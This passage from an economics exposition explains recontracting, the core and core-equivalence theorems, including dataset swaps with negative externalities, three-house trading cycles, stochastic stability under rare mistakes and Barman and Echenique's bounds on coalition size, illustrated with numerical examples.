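Some American programmes also issue vouchers. A donor gives a kidney at a convenient time, and a patient they have named gets priority for a transplant later. The voucher works like the record of payments that could replace money in Ostroy and Starr's model, and it also depends on trust. Van de Laar and colleagues mention concerns about whether private organisations will honour these promises over many years, though they know of no systematic breaches.

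### Goods that can be copied

There can also be too much exchange. Two laboratories that swap datasets both keep their own, but each may dislike its rivals getting more data. In the model in *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (Yang and Kandasamy, 2026), each participant's utility is the number of goods it has, minus a fraction β of the number each rival has. The fraction can differ between pairs of rivals but is always below 1, so two rivals who each have something the other lacks both gain from a swap.

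In one of their examples, three firms have one dataset each, and β is 0.9 for every pair. Each firm's initial utility is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The firms then swap copies two at a time:

| After | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Firms 1 and 2 swap | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Firms 1 and 3 swap | −0.6 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Firms 2 and 3 swap | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

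Each swap raises the utilities of the two firms involved by 0.1 and lowers the third firm's by 1.8. Trade stops only when every firm has everything, which leaves all three worse off than at the start. A firm can't protect itself by refusing to trade, because the other two can still swap with each other.

Without such side effects, every efficient allocation is pairwise optimal. Here the initial allocation is efficient, but every pair wants to leave it. Yang and Kandasamy contrast this with ordinary exchange, where they say an allocation is efficient exactly when no mutually beneficial swaps remain. The three-house stall shows that this isn't true in general.

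The core doesn't fit this setting well either. With four firms, one dataset each and the same β, sharing everything gives each firm a utility of 4 − 0.9 × 12 = −6.8. Three firms that share only among themselves get −3.3 each, and two that do so get −1.6 each if the others don't trade. Small groups therefore have a reason to break away, but they are not stable because their members can still gain by trading with outsiders. What a group can achieve also depends on what everyone else does.

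Whether more sharing can help everyone depends on how strongly the firms compete. If every firm gets one more dataset, each firm's utility changes by 1 minus the sum of its β values. When this change is zero or negative for every firm, and no firm starts with all the data, further sharing cannot make some firms better off without hurting others, because the firm that gains the fewest datasets would be no better off even if its rivals gained equally few. When the change is positive for every firm, an allocation is efficient exactly when at least one firm has all the data.

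Even then, swaps between pairs can stall. Yang and Kandasamy don't allow participants to pass on goods they have received from others, since licences often forbid this. In an example with nine datasets, three firms swap in pairs until each has eight. The first firm lacks a dataset that only the third can supply, the third lacks one that only the second can supply, and the second lacks one that only the first can supply. No pair can trade, but a three-way exchange would give each firm its missing dataset and make all three better off.

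Yang and Kandasamy's procedure avoids this stall by going back over the planned swaps and changing which goods the firms exchange. In simulations with up to a million trials per setting, at least one firm always ended up with every good. They have not proved that this always happens, but if it does, the procedure is efficient whenever competition is weak enough for equal extra sharing to benefit everyone.

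## Cancelling earlier contracts: recontracting and the core

As the apple sale showed, trade can end at an efficient allocation outside the core. Suppose Olga owns a house that is worth 0 to her, 10 to Rex and 8 to Tess. Both buyers have plenty of money, and everyone's utility is their money plus the value of the house if they own it. If Olga sells the house to Rex for 3, the result is efficient because he values it most. But if she sold it to Tess for 5 instead, Olga would get 2 more and Tess would gain 3, so the two of them block the sale to Rex.

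In the core, Rex buys the house at a price between 8 and 10. If he paid less than 8, Olga and Tess could both do better by trading with each other, and if he paid more than 10, he would be better off keeping his money. Tess neither pays nor receives anything, because Olga and Rex can produce the whole gain of 10 without her.

If deals are final, Olga can end up with anything from 0 to 10, but Rex still gets the house. Even if she sells it to Tess for 5, Tess can resell it to Rex for 7. In this example, the freedom to cancel a sale affects only how people share the gain, not how efficient trade is.

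### Why utilities can fall along the way

Under recontracting, a sale is only a provisional agreement, and Olga can drop it when she gets a better offer. The bidding might go like this:

| Agreement | Olga's gain | Rex's gain | Tess's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex buys for 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Tess buys for 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Rex buys for 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Tess buys for 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
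| Rex buys for 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 10 |

Tess can't beat 8.5 without losing money, so the last agreement stands. Olga's gain has risen at every step, but Rex's has gone from 7 to 0, then to 3, 0 and 1.5. The total gain falls whenever Tess becomes the buyer. The convergence argument for final deals relied on utilities that never fall, so it doesn't work here, because anyone left out of a new agreement loses whatever the old one gave them.

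Edgeworth believed that recontracting would lead to the core, but he described the process unclearly and sometimes gave conflicting examples. *The Emergence of Cooperative Outcomes* (Milionis and Kaihatsu, 2011) points out that convergence remained a conjecture for about a hundred years, until Feldman, in *Recontracting Stability* (1974), and Green proved it for close variants of Edgeworth's process in a large class of economies.

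In both Feldman's and Green's models, the traders start from an arbitrary allocation, and every coalition has some chance of meeting in each period. When a coalition meets, its members can leave things as they are or redistribute their own endowments in a way that makes all of them better off. The models differ in what happens to everybody else (Serrano and Volij, 2003, *Mistakes in Cooperation*). Suppose Olga has agreed to sell her house to Rex, and Vic has agreed to sell a similar one to Tess. If Olga and Tess make a deal with each other instead, Rex and Vic lose their partners. In Feldman's model, Vic gets his house back and Rex gets his money back, and they can trade only if they meet later. In Green's model, the people left behind move straight to an efficient allocation of what they own, so Vic sells to Rex at once if Rex values the house more than Vic does.

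### What convergence requires

The bidding for Olga's house shows how a proof can work without relying on rising utilities. Suppose that in each period one of the three pairs meets at random and picks a price uniformly at random from those that would make both of them better off.

1. If Tess is the buyer at a price below 8, Olga and Rex have a 1/3 chance of meeting next. They choose a price between the current one and 10. Prices from 8 to 10 make up at least a fifth of that range, so the chance of reaching the core in one period is at least 1/15.
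2. If Rex is the buyer at a price below 8, Olga and Tess have to meet first, which again has a 1/3 chance. So the chance of reaching the core within two periods is at least 1/45.
3. This minimum never shrinks, however long the bidding has gone on. With probability one, they therefore reach the core in finite time, and nobody can then break the agreement.

Green proves that this kind of convergence happens in finite time with probability one, provided the core is large enough for random proposals to land in it. In the apple economy, where the two buyers value the apple equally, the only price in the core is 5 nuts. If each new offer is equally likely to be anywhere between the old price and 5, the gap between the price and 5 halves on average with every offer. The price gets as close to 5 as we like but never reaches it. *The Equivalence of the Minimal Dominant Set and the Myopic Stable Set*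 (Herings and Kóczy, 2020) accordingly describes the early results as showing that recontracting reaches the core almost surely or approximately.

The argument also fails if the core is empty. Herings and Kóczy give the example of three people who decide by majority how to divide a sum of money, say 100 euros. If two of them take 50 each, the third can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The person now left out can then make a better offer, so the process moves endlessly among agreements in which two people share everything and the third gets nothing. An exchange economy with a Walrasian equilibrium doesn't have this problem, because the equilibrium is in the core, but the traders still need a way to reach the core.

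### A cycle that misses the core

Serrano and Volij show that recontracting can miss the core in the three-house market from the previous section where any two owners would gain by swapping. (They number the owners differently.)

| Owner | House owned | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, A |
| 2 | B | C, A, B |
| 3 | C | A, B, C |

The only core allocation is the three-way exchange that gives everyone their first choice, and it is also the only Walrasian allocation. But suppose owners 1 and 2 meet first and agree to swap. Recontracting then goes through these three agreements and returns to the first:

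| Agreement | Owner 1 has | Owner 2 has | Owner 3 has | Who breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 swap | B (1st choice) | A (2nd) | C (3rd) | 2 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 swap | A (3rd) | C (1st) | B (2nd) | 1 and 3 |
| 1 and 3 swap | C (2nd) | B (3rd) | A (1st) | 1 and 2 |

The previous section described this cycle for a market where only pairs could trade. In Serrano and Volij's model, all three owners can also meet, but this doesn't end the cycle. A coalition can act only if every member gains, and under each agreement one owner already has their first choice. The three-way exchange would give that owner the same house, so the three can't agree to it.

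At the endowments, all three owners would gain from the three-way exchange, so the outcome depends on who meets first. If the three pairs and the full group are all equally likely to meet first, the market has a 3/4 chance of entering the cycle, which it then never leaves.

If deals are final, by contrast, swaps between pairs lead from these endowments to the Walrasian allocation whichever pair starts. If owners 1 and 2 swap first, owner 2 can keep house A and trade it to owner 3 for C. Under recontracting, owner 2 has to return A before dealing with owner 3 and can offer only B, which is owner 3's second choice.

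Recontracting does better, however, in the market where no two owners will swap. Pairs can never start trading there, while recontracting reaches the core as soon as all three owners meet. This advantage comes from allowing larger groups, not from cancelling contracts, because the three owners would reach the same allocation even if their trades were final.

Serrano and Volij prove that, in any market of this kind, their process either stops at a core allocation or moves forever among allocations outside the core. Their rule is less disruptive than Feldman's because people outside a new coalition keep their current houses when possible and otherwise return to their original ones. Nobody in a lasting cycle is worse off than with their original house, because anyone who was could take it back without the others' consent.

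### Rare mistakes

Serrano and Volij then let people occasionally agree to deals that don't benefit them. Someone makes a minor mistake by agreeing to a deal that leaves them as well off as before, and a serious one by agreeing to a deal that makes them worse off. People accept the first kind of deal with probability ε and the second with probability ε^λ, where λ is a whole number. If ε = 0.01 and λ = 2, they accept the first kind once in 100 times and the second once in 10,000.

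Mistakes can undo any agreement, so the process never stops permanently. An allocation is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the process spends there does not approach zero as ε does.

In the three-house market, the cycle can end if the owner who already has their first choice makes the minor mistake of agreeing to the three-way exchange, from which the other two gain. Once everyone has their first choice, only a serious mistake can change the allocation. For example, an owner might take back their own house, which would return the others to their own houses too. Suppose all seven coalitions, including single owners, are equally likely to meet, and that a coalition always acts when every member can gain. With λ = 2, the market is then at the Walrasian allocation about 98% of the time if ε = 0.01, and about 99.8% of the time if ε = 0.001.

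Serrano and Volij's main theorem extends this to any number of owners with strict preferences, meaning that nobody likes two houses equally. If n owners trade and λ is greater than n − 2, the Walrasian allocation is the only stochastically stable one. The proof compares how hard it is to leave that allocation with how hard it is to reach it.

- *Leaving it takes a serious mistake.* With strict preferences, no coalition can use its endowments to improve on the Walrasian allocation for some members without hurting others. Any move away from it therefore makes somebody in the coalition worse off.
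- *Reaching it takes only minor mistakes.* Alvin Roth and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1977 that, from any other allocation, some coalition could take the houses its members get in the Walrasian allocation, with some of them gaining and none losing. Members who already have those houses are indifferent, so they have to make minor mistakes. At most n − 2 people need to do so, because two allocations of houses can't differ for only one person.

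The condition on λ ensures that a single serious mistake is rarer than all these minor mistakes happening together. This is plausible for three owners but extreme for larger markets. With ten owners, λ has to be at least 9, so if ε is 0.01, the condition holds only if people accept a harmful deal at most once in a billion billion opportunities. Serrano and Volij acknowledge that if λ is fixed and the market grows, the process may also spend a lasting share of its time at other allocations.

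They also consider a weaker rule, under which a coalition can act if at least one member gains and none loses. With strict preferences, the theorem holds under this rule without any condition on λ. In the three-house market, the full group would break the cycle the first time it met, without anyone making a mistake. The original cycle thus depends on people refusing trades that would help others and leave themselves no worse off. The 2008 published version confirms the main findings under the weaker rule.

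### People who don't mind which house they get

The theorem can fail if people are indifferent between some houses. In Serrano and Volij's simplest example, owner 1 has house A and likes both houses equally, while owner 2 has house B and prefers A. A swap would be a Pareto improvement, but owner 1 would gain nothing, so agreeing to it counts as a minor mistake, as does taking A back afterwards. If all coalitions are equally likely to meet, the owners hold their original houses half the time, however rare mistakes are, even though this allocation is inefficient.

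Indifference can also keep a cycle going. Suppose a fourth owner joins the three-house market with house D and likes all four houses equally. Owner 1 likes D best, and owners 2 and 3 like it least. If no one makes mistakes, owner 4 never joins a coalition because he can never gain, so the other three can cycle as before.

There are now five core allocations, but one minor mistake by owner 4 can undo any of them. Suppose he has swapped D for another house and then takes D back. The others can't keep what they had, so they return to their own houses. If two of the first three then agree to swap, the cycle begins again. Another minor mistake, such as a swap between owners 1 and 4, can end it. As mistakes become rarer, these moves become rarer together, so the share of time spent in the cycle doesn't shrink to zero.

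In one core allocation, owner 1 has D, owner 2 has A, owner 3 has B and owner 4 has C. No coalition can make all its members better off, but reaching this allocation from the cycle or from any other core allocation takes at least two minor mistakes, while leaving it takes only one. So in this market, recontracting is likely to visit some allocations outside the core far more often than this one.

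Milionis and Kaihatsu calculate how often the process reaches each allocation in the long run. They find that it more often reaches core allocations that benefit more people, and those that require only a few people to trade. In *A dynamic recontracting process for multiple-type housing markets* (2011), Klaus, Bochet and Walzl study people who exchange several kinds of indivisible goods, such as houses and cars. Cycles outside the core can also occur in these markets, and adding rare mistakes to the process never eliminates any of them.

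### Shorter paths when people can share the gains

In the three-house cycle, a small payment to the owner who already has their first choice would bring about the three-way exchange. The other two owners could afford it, since both would gain. Many later results therefore assume transferable utility: each coalition can earn a certain amount and divide it among its members in any way. Olga and Rex can earn 10 together, Olga and Tess 8, and Rex and Tess nothing.

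Kóczy and Lauwers (2002), in *The Coalition Structure Core Is Accessible*, prove that if the core of such a game isn't empty, a finite sequence of recontracts leads to it from any starting point. Their version of the core lets people work in separate groups if this earns more than working together. Herings and Kóczy add that the core is then the smallest set of outcomes that recontracting can always reach and never leaves. They also cite a counterexample showing that this can fail when people can't transfer utility.

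A path may still be much longer than it needs to be. Kóczy (2002), in *The Core Can Be Accessed in a Bounded Number of Steps*, considers three people who can earn 3 together. Any two can earn 2, and nobody can earn anything alone. The only core allocation gives each person 1. Suppose they start with 1/8, 15/8 and 1, and a coalition can act if some members gain and none lose. They might recontract as follows:

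(1/8, 15/8, 1) → (1/4, 1, 7/4) → (1/2, 3/2, 1) → (1, 1, 1).

At each step, the first person joins whichever of the other two has 1, and they divide 2 between them. The first person's share doubles each time, so a share that starts at 1/2^m takes m steps to reach 1. But the first and third people could have agreed to take 1 each in a single step, which would have left 1 for the second. Kóczy proves that, for any given game, people can use such shortcuts to reach the core within some fixed number of steps, wherever they start.

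*On the number of blocks required to access the core* reduces this number to n(n − 1)/2 for n people. Ten people need at most 45 recontracts, and 100 need at most 4,950. These are limits on the shortest path, and people who recontract at random may take much longer. If a path had 45 steps and each had a one in ten chance of being next, the chance of following it without a detour would be 1 in 10⁴⁵. There may be many other paths, but the bound alone doesn't show that recontracting is fast.

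Newton (2012), in *Recontracting and stochastic stability in cooperative games*, gives a process that converges to the core without random errors. The process does not require convexity, the assumption that the benefit of joining a coalition grows with the coalition's size. Newton then adds rare errors to see which core allocations survive. For a common class of utility functions, the surviving allocations are those that give the poorest person as much as possible.

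*Stochastic stability under logit choice in coalitional bargaining problems* (Sawa 2018) reaches a slightly different conclusion. In its model, people are less likely to make a mistake when they would lose more by it, and the allocations that survive give the richest person as little as possible. Suppose three people can earn 12 together, one of them can earn 6 alone, and the other two can earn nothing without that person. In the core, the first person gets at least 6. Sawa's criterion keeps that person's share as close to 6 as the core permits but allows the other two to split the rest unequally. Newton's criterion gives the other two about 3 each. Neither model assumes that people care about fairness, so the relatively equal outcomes come from the way mistakes accumulate.

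### Whether people can really cancel their contracts

According to HET Website's *Determinacy Restored*, Edgeworth's contemporaries found recontracting unrealistic, or at least incomplete, since it doesn't settle where in the core people end up. Olga and Rex, for example, still have to bargain over a price between 8 and 10. Edgeworth agreed that bargaining skill would matter, but he disliked this and thought the two sides should choose the core allocation with the highest total utility. That rule wouldn't settle Olga and Rex's price, because total utility is 10 at every core price.

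Alfred Marshall treated contracts as binding exchanges and argued that barter would still have a definite outcome if an extra unit of money was always worth the same to each trader. The house example satisfies this condition, and Rex does get the house whether or not people can cancel contracts. In an 1891 reply, Edgeworth pointed out that Marshall's condition determines how much of the good changes hands but not how much people pay for it. The price of 3 in the first sale, for example, depends on Olga meeting Rex before she hears from Tess.

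The usual defence of recontracting is that the contracts are only proposals. Olga hasn't sold anything when she agrees to a price of 3, and she can keep listening to offers until she hands over the keys. A second defence comes from Edgeworth's later account, in which day labourers complete their contracts but can make new ones the next morning from the same starting point. Both defences are reasonable for these cases, but they don't apply to goods that people have already consumed or to a kidney transplant.

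When contracts can be cancelled but not for free, the outcome depends on how much cancelling costs. Suppose Olga loses c if she breaks an agreement. Tess can offer her at most 8, which would leave her with 8 − c, so a sale to Rex lasts at any price of at least 8 − c. If c is 1, prices from 7 to 10 can last, which is close to the core. If c is 8 or more, any price Olga and Rex agree on can last.

Higher cancellation costs can also keep an inefficient agreement in place. If c is 3 and Olga has agreed to sell to Tess for 7.5, Rex can't persuade her to cancel, because even a price of 10 would leave her with only 7. Rex can then get the house only by buying it from Tess after the first sale goes through. So a market where cancelling is expensive depends more on resale.

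The models also assume that people don't look ahead. In the three-house cycle, owner 2 leaves owner 1 for a better house and, one agreement later, is back with the worst house. Someone who had been through this a few times would probably stop breaking agreements and propose the three-way exchange, and the owner holding their first choice would have good reason to accept before losing it. Sawa compares his results with models in which people foresee everything. In those models, the outcome depends on how often each person gets to make a proposal, which makes little difference when people think only about the next deal.

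## Small coalitions in large economies

Competition from Tess narrowed the price of Olga's house to between 8 and 10, but Olga and Rex still had to bargain within that range. Edgeworth expected such ranges to shrink as more people joined the market. HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture* restates his claim in modern terms: with finitely many traders, the core is usually larger than the set of Walrasian allocations, it shrinks as traders are added, and with infinitely many it contains only Walrasian allocations. Edgeworth thought that people in large markets would keep recontracting until they reached the same outcome as price-takers, even though they didn't take prices as given.

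### Copies of the same traders

The second employer and second worker in Edgeworth's example were copies of the first pair. We can copy Liv, who has 3 apples and 1 nut, and Max, who has 1 apple and 3 nuts, in the same way. Each person's utility is still their number of apples times their number of nuts, and in the Walrasian equilibrium everyone gets 2 of each.

With two Livs and two Maxes, both Livs must be treated alike in the core, and so must both Maxes. Otherwise, the worse-off Liv and the worse-off Max could leave and trade so that each got the average bundle for their type. At least one of them would prefer that to their original bundle, and could share a little of the gain with the other.

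Suppose each Liv gets 1.8 of each good, for a utility of 3.24, and each Max gets 2.2, for a utility of 4.84. Both Livs and one Max own 7 apples and 5 nuts between them. If each Liv takes 2.2 apples and 1.55 nuts, and Max takes 2.6 apples and 1.9 nuts, their utilities rise to 3.41 and 4.94. So these three block the allocation, and the other Max is left without a partner. More copies make further coalitions possible:

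| Copies of each trader | Coalition that sets Liv's minimum | Amount of each good a Liv can get in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liv alone | 1.732 to 2.268 |
| 2 | 2 Livs and 1 Max | 1.916 to 2.084 |
| 3 | 3 Livs and 2 Maxes | 1.950 to 2.050 |
| 10 | 10 Livs and 9 Maxes | 1.987 to 2.013 |
| 100 | 100 Livs and 99 Maxes | 1.9987 to 2.0013 |

In 1963 Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved the general result for any number of types and goods. If an allocation stays in the core however many copies of the economy we add, it is Walrasian. They assumed that preferences are continuous, that everyone wants more of every good, and that people strictly prefer the average of two equally good bundles to either one. Border (2006), in *Core of a replica economy*, gives a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

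1. For each type, collect all the changes to the endowment that would leave a person of that type better off than under the allocation.
2. Suppose some weighted average of these changes is zero for every good, with a weight of 0.6 on a change for Liv and 0.4 on a change for Max. Then three Livs and two Maxes can make the changes among themselves, so they block the allocation.
3. The weights may not be fractions. But since preferences are continuous, fractions close enough to them also work, and their common denominator gives the size of a blocking coalition.
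4. If no coalition blocks in any replica, no such average is zero. The averages form a convex set that doesn't contain zero, so a plane through zero has the whole set on one side. The plane defines prices at which no beneficial change has a negative cost. Nobody can therefore get a better bundle for less than their endowment is worth.

(Strictly, a Walrasian equilibrium requires better bundles to cost more than the endowment. This follows if, for example, everyone starts with some of every good.)

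The theorem needs coalitions of any size because of the third step, where the common denominator can be arbitrarily large. If each Liv gets 1.999 of each good, the smallest coalition that can block has 126 Livs and 125 Maxes. Organising it would hardly be worthwhile, because no coalition of any size could gain more than the equivalent of a millionth of an apple and a millionth of a nut per member. In this economy, at least, large coalitions are needed only to remove trivial departures from the Walrasian allocation.

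### Any share of an infinite population

In 1964 Robert Aumann modelled a market with a continuum of traders, so many that each one is negligible, and proved that its core consists exactly of the Walrasian allocations. The size of a coalition in this model is its share of the population. In 1972 three short papers in one issue of *Econometrica* examined how large the blocking coalitions have to be.

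Schmeidler (1972) showed in *A Remark on the Core of an Atomless Economy* that small coalitions are enough to block any allocation that can be blocked. Evren and Hüsseinov (2008) explain in *Theorems on the core of an economy with infinitely many commodities* that if a coalition can block an allocation, part of it can too, using the same bundles, and this part can be any smaller share of the population. For example, with two types of people, if a coalition of two-thirds Livs and one-third Maxes can block, so can 1% of its Livs together with 1% of its Maxes. When everybody is different, the proof needs a theorem of Lyapunov's, which the HET Website applies step by step. The theorem guarantees that some part of the coalition has exactly 1% of its members and exactly 1% of its net trade in every good. Since the whole coalition's trades balance, so do those of this part.

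Birgit Grodal proved that the small coalition can also consist of a few clusters of very similar people, where the limit on the number of clusters depends only on the number of goods. Karl Vind proved that blocking coalitions can also be large, containing any share of the population below 100%. For instance, if each Liv gets 1.9 of each good, a coalition of all the Livs and nine-tenths of the Maxes, or 95% of the population, could block. Evren and Hüsseinov see Vind's result as an argument for the core, since an arbitrarily large majority would be better off rejecting any allocation outside it. *Characterizations of equilibrium allocations in an economy with public goods* (2025) extends Schmeidler's and Vind's results to economies where people also share the cost of public projects.

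Blocking coalitions are also common. Greenberg, Weber and Yamazaki (2004) show in *On blocking coalitions* that in large finite economies with smooth preferences, about half of all coalitions in any given range of population shares can block an efficient allocation that is far enough from Walrasian. The proportion can't be much higher, because if a coalition and everyone outside it could both do better, the allocation would not be efficient. In the example where each Liv gets 1.9, a coalition can block if Livs make up more than half but less than about 70% of it. In a large population, three in eight randomly chosen groups of three meet this condition, as do almost half of all groups of 101.

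But a small share can still be a lot of people. One per cent of a million is 10,000, and in a continuum every positive share contains infinitely many. In a small economy, limiting the share of the population that can join a coalition can matter a lot. With two Livs and two Maxes, a limit of half the population allows only pairs, and the range for each Liv widens again to between 1.73 and 2.27. With 1,000 of each, the same limit allows coalitions of 1,000 people and widens the range by only about 0.0001 at each end. HET Website cites a 1974 proof by M. Ali Khan that limits on the share enlarge the core only slightly when the economy is large but finite.

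Another approach models the population as a continuum but allows only coalitions with a finite number of members, with no upper limit on that number. *f-Core Equivalence* builds on a 1989 result of Hammond, Kaneko and Wooders that the allocations that no such coalition can block are again the Walrasian ones.

### A fixed number of people

*The Edgeworth Conjecture with Small Coalitions and Approximate Equilibria in Large Economies* (Barman and Echenique, 2019) limits the number of coalition members directly, by defining the κ-core as the set of allocations that no coalition of κ or fewer people blocks. In Liv and Max's economy, coalitions of up to three people are enough to keep each Liv between 1.916 and 2.084, whether the economy has four traders or four million. Coalitions of up to 19 narrow that range to between 1.987 and 2.013.

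Barman and Echenique prove a similar result for h types of people and ℓ goods. As in Debreu and Scarf's theorem, the economy consists of copies of the same types, at least κ of each. Everyone wants more of every good, and marginal utilities vary continuously and never exceed λ. Over a large enough region around the endowments, utility functions must also be strongly concave, meaning that they curve downwards at a rate of at least α in every direction. Utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 for bundles available in the original economy.

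The result is that every allocation in the κ-core is approximately Walrasian, with an error of at most ε. This means that there are prices, adding up to 1, that meet two conditions. The value of each person's bundle differs from the value of their endowment by at most ε, and any bundle they like better costs more than their endowment's value minus ε/h. It is enough that

κ ≥ (16/α)(λℓh/ε + h²/ε²).

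For given α and λ, the coalition size is at most of order h²ℓ/ε². The total population doesn't appear in the formula, so the same coalition size works for every larger economy. Once the error is small, halving it requires coalitions about four times as large.

With three types and a permitted error of 0.1, or a tenth of the average person's wealth, h²/ε² is only 900, but the factor 16/α can be very large. Barman and Echenique illustrate their assumptions with a utility function that adds up √(xⱼ + θ) over all goods and divides the sum by a constant to fit the scale. If θ is 1 and the original economy has three units of each of three goods, their formulas give an α of about one three-millionth and a κ of more than 40 billion. The guarantee would then apply only to economies with many more people than there are on Earth.

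That number is an upper limit, and much smaller coalitions may be enough. For Liv and Max, coalitions of three are enough to bring everyone's spending within 0.084 of their wealth of 2, and the size needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The theorem is more useful for showing that a fixed size is enough than for estimating that size.

### Rounding the weights

The proof avoids the coalitions of unlimited size in Debreu and Scarf's theorem by rounding the weights more coarsely. Suppose a blocking plan needs Livs to make up 70.71% of a coalition. Matching this exactly takes 10,000 people, but a coalition of ten with seven Livs comes close. The coarser mixture works if the plan has enough goods left over to absorb the rounding error.

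If an allocation isn't approximately Walrasian, some weighted average of changes that benefit people uses δ = ε/h less of every good than they own. The approximate Carathéodory theorem then gives the number of people needed. If each change has length at most γ in the space of goods, some equally weighted average of k of them comes within δ of the original average once k is at least 8γ²/δ². The k changes can include repeats, which correspond to several people of the same type.

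Random sampling shows why a limited number of people is enough. If we draw k changes at random, with probabilities equal to the original weights, their average typically differs from the original average by an amount proportional to γ/√k, however many goods there are. Since this error is smaller than the surplus, the k people still have some of every good left over, so they can block. Strong concavity limits γ by ensuring that the plan doesn't depend on extremely large trades.

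### Testing an allocation

Barman and Echenique use the same geometry in an algorithm that tests whether a given allocation is approximately Walrasian. The algorithm checks whether any weighted average of beneficial changes leaves a surplus of exactly δ of every good. If one does, no suitable prices exist. Otherwise, a plane that separates this surplus from the possible averages provides the prices.

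The algorithm runs in polynomial time without having to examine coalitions one by one. It works even if everyone is of a different type, and it needs only a way to look up utilities and marginal utilities. It can also be adapted to concave utilities made up of linear pieces. Finding an equilibrium is computationally hard for these utilities, so checking a proposed equilibrium allocation can be much easier than finding one.

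This test is stricter than the efficiency test, because each person's bundle must also be worth about as much as their endowment at the prices. For example, the allocation after Ann sold her apple for 2 nuts is efficient but fails the new test if ε is small enough.

Mas-Colell (1979), in *A refinement of the core equivalence theorem*, had already found a limit on the size of the coalitions needed. According to Barman and Echenique, his theorem requires much weaker assumptions and doesn't need copies of the same types, but it limits only the average gap between the value of people's bundles and the value of their endowments. If the average gap among 1,000 people is 0.01, one person's gap could be as large as 5, with tiny gaps in the other direction for everyone else. To ensure that nobody's gap exceeds 0.01, the limit on the average must tighten as the population grows, which makes the coalition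 size in his theorem depend on the number of people.

### A thousand copies of the stall

None of these results makes trade between pairs sufficient. Suppose there are 1,000 Fays, 1,000 Guses and 1,000 Hals, all with the holdings at which the original three stalled. As with the twins, people of the same type have nothing to gain from trading with each other, and people of different types still can't trade. So none of the 4,498,500 pairs can trade, and the allocation is pairwise optimal. It also wastes the same share of the goods as the original three-person allocation.

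If the traders form 1,000 trios with one person of each type, every trio can make the original three-way exchange, and together they realise all the gains from trade. *Large Games and Economies with Effective Small Groups* (2015) calls small groups effective if groups below some fixed size can realise all or almost all the gains from collective activity. This economy meets that definition when groups can have up to three members, but groups of at most two cannot realise any of the gains.

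The improving trios are common, since about 22% of all groups of three contain one person of each type. Traders who met three at a time would soon find one. Longer rings are harder to find by chance. In an economy made of many copies of the ten-trader circle, each improving group still needs all ten types, and only about one in 2,800 random groups of ten has them.

This is consistent with the core theorems, which allow coalitions of more than two. If the stalled holdings are the endowments, no pair blocks them, so the allocation is in the 2-core. Every trio with one person of each type does block them, so it is not in the 3-core. The allocation is not close to a Walrasian equilibrium either. Equal prices of 1/3 come closest to supporting it, but at these prices a Fay could get her current utility for 1/2, while her holdings are worth 2/3. Under Barman and Echenique's definition, the error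 is therefore at least 1/2, however many copies there are.

The theorems also assume that everyone values every good and has curved preferences, which isn't true of Fay, Gus and Hal. But different preferences wouldn't end the stall. Suppose Fay's utility is

4√(2x₁ + 2) + 2√(2x₂ + 2) + 0.8√(x₃ + 1),

and Gus and Hal have the corresponding functions for their own favourite, second-best and third goods. These functions meet all of Barman and Echenique's conditions. At the stalled holdings, the marginal utilities of the three goods are 2, 1 and 0.4. Since 0.4 is less than half the marginal utility of the second-best good, no pair can trade, and the three-way exchange is still an improvement if the amounts are small enough.

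The core theorems also assume that people can return to their endowments. If deals are final, a large population doesn't narrow the outcome, even where pairs are enough for efficiency. Suppose a million Livs each meet one Max and trade until the pair has no gains left. Some Livs may end up with 1.8 of each good and others with 2.2. Everyone then has as many apples as nuts, so nobody can gain from another trade. Under recontracting, a Liv with 1.8 could join a Max whose partner got 2.2, and both could do better by trading afresh from their endowments.

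New traders can restart trade if they differ from the existing ones. Una alone, with one unit of each good, could make her three trades with each of the 1,000 trios in turn, and all 3,000 trades would be between pairs.
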